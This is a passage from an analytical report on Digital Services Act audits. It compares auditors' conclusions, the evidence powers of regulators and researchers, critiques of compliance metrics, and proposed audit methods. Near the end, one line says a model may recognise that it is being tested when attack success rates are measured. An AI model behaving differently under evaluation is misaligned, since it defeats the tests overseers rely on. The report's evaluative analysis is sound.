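5. The auditor gives an overall opinion, which is negative if even one conclusion is negative.

The platform then has a month to report how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them.

Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. Suppose the short-video app says that children's accounts block messages from strangers. If an auditor checks 59 randomly chosen children's accounts and all of them have the block, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of children's accounts lack it. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% lack it, the auditor would need to check 299 accounts and find the block on all of them. The regulation sets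 no confidence level or sample size, but the auditor has to justify its sample in the report.

The auditor's criteria start from the platform's own benchmarks, which is a serious weakness. If the app's benchmark is to review 95% of user reports within a day, an auditor can check that precisely, and the app can pass even if children rarely report grooming. An auditor who thinks the benchmark is too weak can say so in a comment, but the conclusion is still positive.

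The rules require auditors to assess whether mitigation measures are effective, partly by comparing how the platform addressed the risk before and after introducing them. The platform must give auditors access to data, staff and testing environments. An auditor could therefore ask YouTube for experimental evidence that its bedtime reminders work, and treat the lack of any as a finding.

### What the auditors concluded

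KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits, published in late 2024 and late 2025. KPMG is one of the auditors. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, Stripchat received a fully positive one, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Temu, which the Commission later fined over its risk assessment, had not published an audit by December 2025.

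The 19 negative overall opinions are a poor measure of how badly the services performed, because failing a single duty is enough to produce one. Only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, but a service with 60 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one has a 98% chance of failing at least one. Even with a 2% chance per duty, it would get a negative overall opinion about 70% of the time.

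The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. The table shows four from the second round.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to their report and how to appeal (Article 16) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors (Article 28) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
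| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors may find more failures in sending notices than in reducing risks to public health because they can look up when a notice went out, whereas nobody has defined how much a platform must reduce a risk. This explanation is likelier than platforms really being worse at sending notices. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process and linked each risk to a measure. For example, three auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch, but none of them said that a particular feature should have had one.

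Auditors can judge a design when they choose to. In the second round of audits, they gave one platform a negative conclusion under the Act's ban on manipulative interfaces because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers.

The share of negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, which KPMG describes as steady improvement. Some of the improvement may be real, but the second round included four new services, and X had replaced an unusually critical auditor. The share also depends on how conclusions are counted. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. Its auditor had given one conclusion per article of the law, and KPMG applied each one to every duty in that article. A single failure under Article 16, which has six paragraphs, could therefore count six times.

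Auditors also use different methods for the same duty. Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Act requires platforms to let users change how a recommender system works. EY's auditors reported checking YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options. On Facebook and Instagram, the same firm's auditors checked that the options existed and were easy to reach. TikTok's auditors at KPMG said they couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether its options had worked throughout the year. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. The audit of YouTube published by Google (2024) also includes a grade, "partial compliance (negative – except for)", that isn't among the three in the Commission's rules.

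Companies were still publishing the 2026 audits in early December, so no comparable totals exist for the third round. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to introduce age verification throughout. FTI identified a specific missing safeguard, as an audit of design should, but auditors can't order changes, and Pornhub hasn't added it.

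### Duties that auditors declined to judge

FTI was also the auditor that X replaced. FTI Consulting's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) records an audit of X that ran from March to August 2024. According to Albert, it was the only first-round audit with negative conclusions on systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but never produced the document. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up while limiting their reach. FTI criticised X for treating this policy purely as a safeguard, when it might create risks too.

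X refused to carry out the recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. It then hired BDO for the audit covering August 2024 to June 2025, which X (2025) published. BDO gave no conclusion on duties under investigation, following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. In the first round, auditors who took the same approach had given no conclusions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

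The association's stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert adds that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Both concerns are understandable, but auditors only have to base their conclusions on the evidence available to them, and the Commission is free to disagree. The guidance leaves a platform without an outside judgment on the duties it is most likely to have broken, perhaps for years if the company appeals. It also produces inconsistent opinions. KPMG notes that X received a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations against it, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

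A positive audit opinion isn't very reassuring either. Stripchat was the only service to receive a fully positive opinion in 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission preliminarily found it and three other pornography sites in breach, according to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach* (2026). Kiprinform's *European Commission finds Pornhub and Stripchat may have breached EU digital rules* reports that the Commission accused Stripchat of misrepresenting its meetings with children's rights groups or not considering them. Stripchat can still contest the findings. The Commission also applied its July 2025 guidelines on minors, which KPMG expects to become the main benchmark only from the 2025/26 audits, but an auditor could have asked for the minutes of those meetings without the guidelines.

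### Other routes to evidence

Regulators have several ways to get evidence without relying on an auditor chosen by the company.

| Route | Who sets the questions | Who examines the evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 37 audit | The auditor, starting from the platform's benchmarks | A firm the platform chooses | Many auditors avoid duties under investigation |
| Commission information request | The Commission | Commission staff | Staff have to know what to ask for |
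| Researcher access under Article 40 | Researchers | Researchers | Requests take time, and platforms can object |
| Ofcom information notice | Ofcom | Ofcom staff | Overseas sites may ignore it |
| Ofcom expert report | Ofcom | An expert Ofcom appoints or approves | It covers one provider at a time |
| AI Office evaluation | The AI Office | Its staff or independent experts | It covers the model more than the service around it |

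The Commission usually starts by requesting information. KPMG counted 58 such requests by January 2026, most often about systemic risk. Fifteen had led to investigations. Five of those investigations had reached preliminary findings and three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. A company that gives misleading answers can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover. In the case against the four pornography sites, the Commission used internal risk reports, data and other documents that it had collected over a year. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission found the sites' assessments focused more on damage to their reputations than on danger to children, which an audit would miss if it only checked whether an assessment exists.

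The Commission can't use an information request to get results from an experiment that a company never ran. It also has to know what to request. A request for every test of autoplay since 2023 that measured use after midnight should produce either a list or an admission that there were none, but if the Commission asks whether autoplay is safe, the company can reply with general arguments.

Article 40 gives outside researchers two kinds of access. Those who meet the Act's conditions can use data that is public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data to study systemic risks or how well platforms reduce them. They must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would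 endanger security or trade secrets. Vetted access has been available only since late October 2025, so there has been little time for finished studies.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. One of the three grounds was that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly through terms that barred them from collecting it automatically. Such terms would make many of the test-account studies described earlier risky. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The 2025 audits, published at about the time of the fine, contained no negative conclusion on Article 40 for any platform. KPMG attributes the limits of the audits' conclusions on that article partly to ongoing investigations and a lack of testing.

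In the UK, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom use an information notice to require a provider to generate new information, including by performing a test, and to let officials watch remotely as an algorithm runs. Ofcom could therefore tell the video app to run its current and proposed feeds on the same set of teenage test accounts and hand over the logs.

Ofcom can also require a report from an expert, whom the Act calls a "skilled person". The provider pays, as it does for an EU audit, but Ofcom appoints the expert or approves the provider's choice. Under that arrangement, X couldn't have replaced FTI with an auditor less likely to criticise it. The power suits a difficult technical question about one service, such as how often an age check fails, but it doesn't give the public a yearly report on every large platform.

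Access for people who evaluate AI systems depends more on the developer's goodwill. The AI Act allows the AI Office to test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and to request access to the model or its source code. The Code of Practice also asks developers of the most capable models to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. The AI Act gives other researchers no right comparable to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Anyone with an account can send a chatbot harmful requests, but the developer may close the account. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the model or a separate filter refused a request, or how many real users have tried the same thing. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act should give researchers access to some data about that service.

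### Keller's warning about measurement

Even with complete access, a regulator can choose a bad measure. In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who works on platform regulation at Stanford, warned that audits push platforms towards whatever is easy to count. Her example is how long a platform takes to resolve complaints. Moderation staff told her they expected regulators to focus on this because it is easy to measure and sounds neutral. But moderators under time pressure may favour rules they can apply with one click. If rushing causes them to get 50 of 100 hard cases wrong instead of 20, the average resolution time falls, but 30 more people receive a wrong decision.

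Keller's objection is partly about the nature of speech. *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (Keller, 2022), written before the Act passed, compared the Act's approach to a factory. She argued that fixed categories work badly when people keep inventing slang and jokes, or reclaim a slur as a term of pride. She did not oppose all measurement, and suggested that reviewing random samples of removals might produce fairer moderation than processing enormous numbers of appeals, many of them from spammers and trolls.

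The audit results fit her prediction well. Auditors were toughest on the timing and content of notices, which platforms can improve without making anyone safer. One moderator at a smaller platform told Keller that her team now spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe".

A regulator can enforce some duties without a metric. The Commission could see from Temu's risk assessment that it relied on general information about online shopping, and a regulator can establish that a company skipped an assessment altogether without measuring anything. The standard reply, that nobody can enforce a duty that nobody measures, is therefore too strong as a general rule, though Keller accepts much of it because she agrees that platforms would otherwise only judge their own compliance. The reply is much more persuasive for the duty to take *effective* measures. Whether bedtime reminders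 are effective depends on how much difference they make, and without a measurement the regulator can only choose between the company's description and its critics'.

Keller's concern about speech also applies much more to some measures than to others. A target for reducing lawful but "harmful" political posts would give a government influence over what people may say. That concern is small for targets on dangerous chargers or on the share of children whom strangers can message. When a measure involves speech, platforms should report wrongful removals and missed violations as well as speed.

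### Proposals for better audits

Part of the problem is that auditors borrowed their methods from finance. Solarova and colleagues explain that the first audits followed an international standard under which auditors inspect records, watch procedures, question staff, get confirmation from third parties and repeat selected steps. These methods work for a payment system whose controls stay the same until somebody changes them. But a recommender system keeps learning from new data, so a check in March may be out of date by June.

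One proposed method is *algorithmic auditing*, in which the auditor simulates users, records how the system responds and analyses the responses. An auditor could use it, for example, to check compliance with the Act's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. A simple version would use 40 accounts registered as 15-year-olds. Half would watch videos about running shoes and half would watch cookery videos, and the auditor would compare the advertisements each group saw. If the first group saw many more advertisements for running shoes, the platform would have to explain why.

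This test-account method is a big improvement on the audits of Facebook and Instagram, where EY accepted a user's stated age as the test of whether the company knew the user was a minor. It shares the weaknesses of other methods that use test accounts, including unrealistic behaviour and noise from personalisation. The auditor would also need some accounts that claim to be 18 but behave like children.

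In their paper on sampling, Sekwenz and colleagues propose basing audits on spot checks of content instead. The auditor draws a sample for one risk, such as posts about candidates during an election, and people with legal training judge each item. Comparing their judgments with the platform's decisions gives an error rate that a second team can check. The method works for illegal content and wrongful removals, but not for harm from autoplay or late-night notifications.

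A third proposal concerns judgments that can't be reduced to a rate. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) presents a decision tree for assessing risks to fundamental rights. The assessor first identifies the part of the service and the people affected, then the right at stake. The assessor then determines whether the service interferes with that right, whether the interference is justified, and how severe, lasting and reversible the consequences are. For a filter that removes posts containing a slur, the assessor would have to record what happens to people who use the word about themselves, and why the platform considers that acceptable.

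The tree makes it easier to find the step at which two assessors disagree, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. Its designers developed it in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using two invented users as test cases. A useful next step would be to give ten auditors the same real feature and see how often they reach the same answer. If they split five to five, the regulator would have a record of the disagreement but not a reliable result.

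None of these methods would stop a company from replacing a critical auditor. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms or creating publicly funded ones. Rotation alone wouldn't have helped with X, which changed auditors voluntarily. Letting the regulator choose or approve the firm, as Ofcom does for expert reports, would deal with the problem more directly.

### Scoring eight measures

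The table applies the six tests to the main measures as companies, regulators and researchers generally use them now. The results are for a regulator that uses its legal powers to get data. "Partly" means a measure passes only under conditions that often don't hold.

| Measure | Fixed definition | Raw data | Reproducible | Linked to design | Comparable | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
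| Removal counts | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Prevalence | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Survey rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Experiment results | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Test purchases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Test accounts | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Attack success rates | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
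| Safeguard assessments | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |

Surveys pass four tests and experiments only one, but these totals are a poor way to choose between them because a survey can't usually show which feature to change. A regulator could use a survey to find out that many teenagers receive unwanted messages, then demand an experiment on the feature that suggests contacts.

Several of the scores are open to dispute:

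- **Removal counts, raw data.** The public EU database contains no posts, so a researcher would score this "No". A regulator can demand the posts.
- **Prevalence, link to design.** Sampling before and after a filter shows what the filter does. A single prevalence figure can't separate the effect of ranking from that of a war.
- **Survey rates, resistance to gaming.** The "Yes" applies to surveys that a regulator or university runs. A company that runs its own can change the questions or stop asking them.
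- **Experiment results, comparability.** Two platforms rarely test the same change on similar users. If a regulator required each of them to switch off autoplay at midnight for a random group, the score would rise to "Partly" or better.
- **Test purchases, reproducibility.** A second laboratory can retest the same charger. A second order from the same listing may bring a different one, so investigators should keep the goods.
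- **Test accounts, link to design.** For a simple safety feature, such as a block on messages from strangers, this could be "Yes". For a feed, the result also depends on how the researcher scripted the account.
- **Attack success rates, resistance to gaming.** Private prompts stop a developer from training on the test, but they don't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.
- **Safeguard assessments, reproducibility.** Another team could repeat the attacks and get a similar result for a simple filter. The "No" reflects the full estimate of added risk, which also depends on the skill of the testers and on experts' guesses about how many people will attempt the harm.
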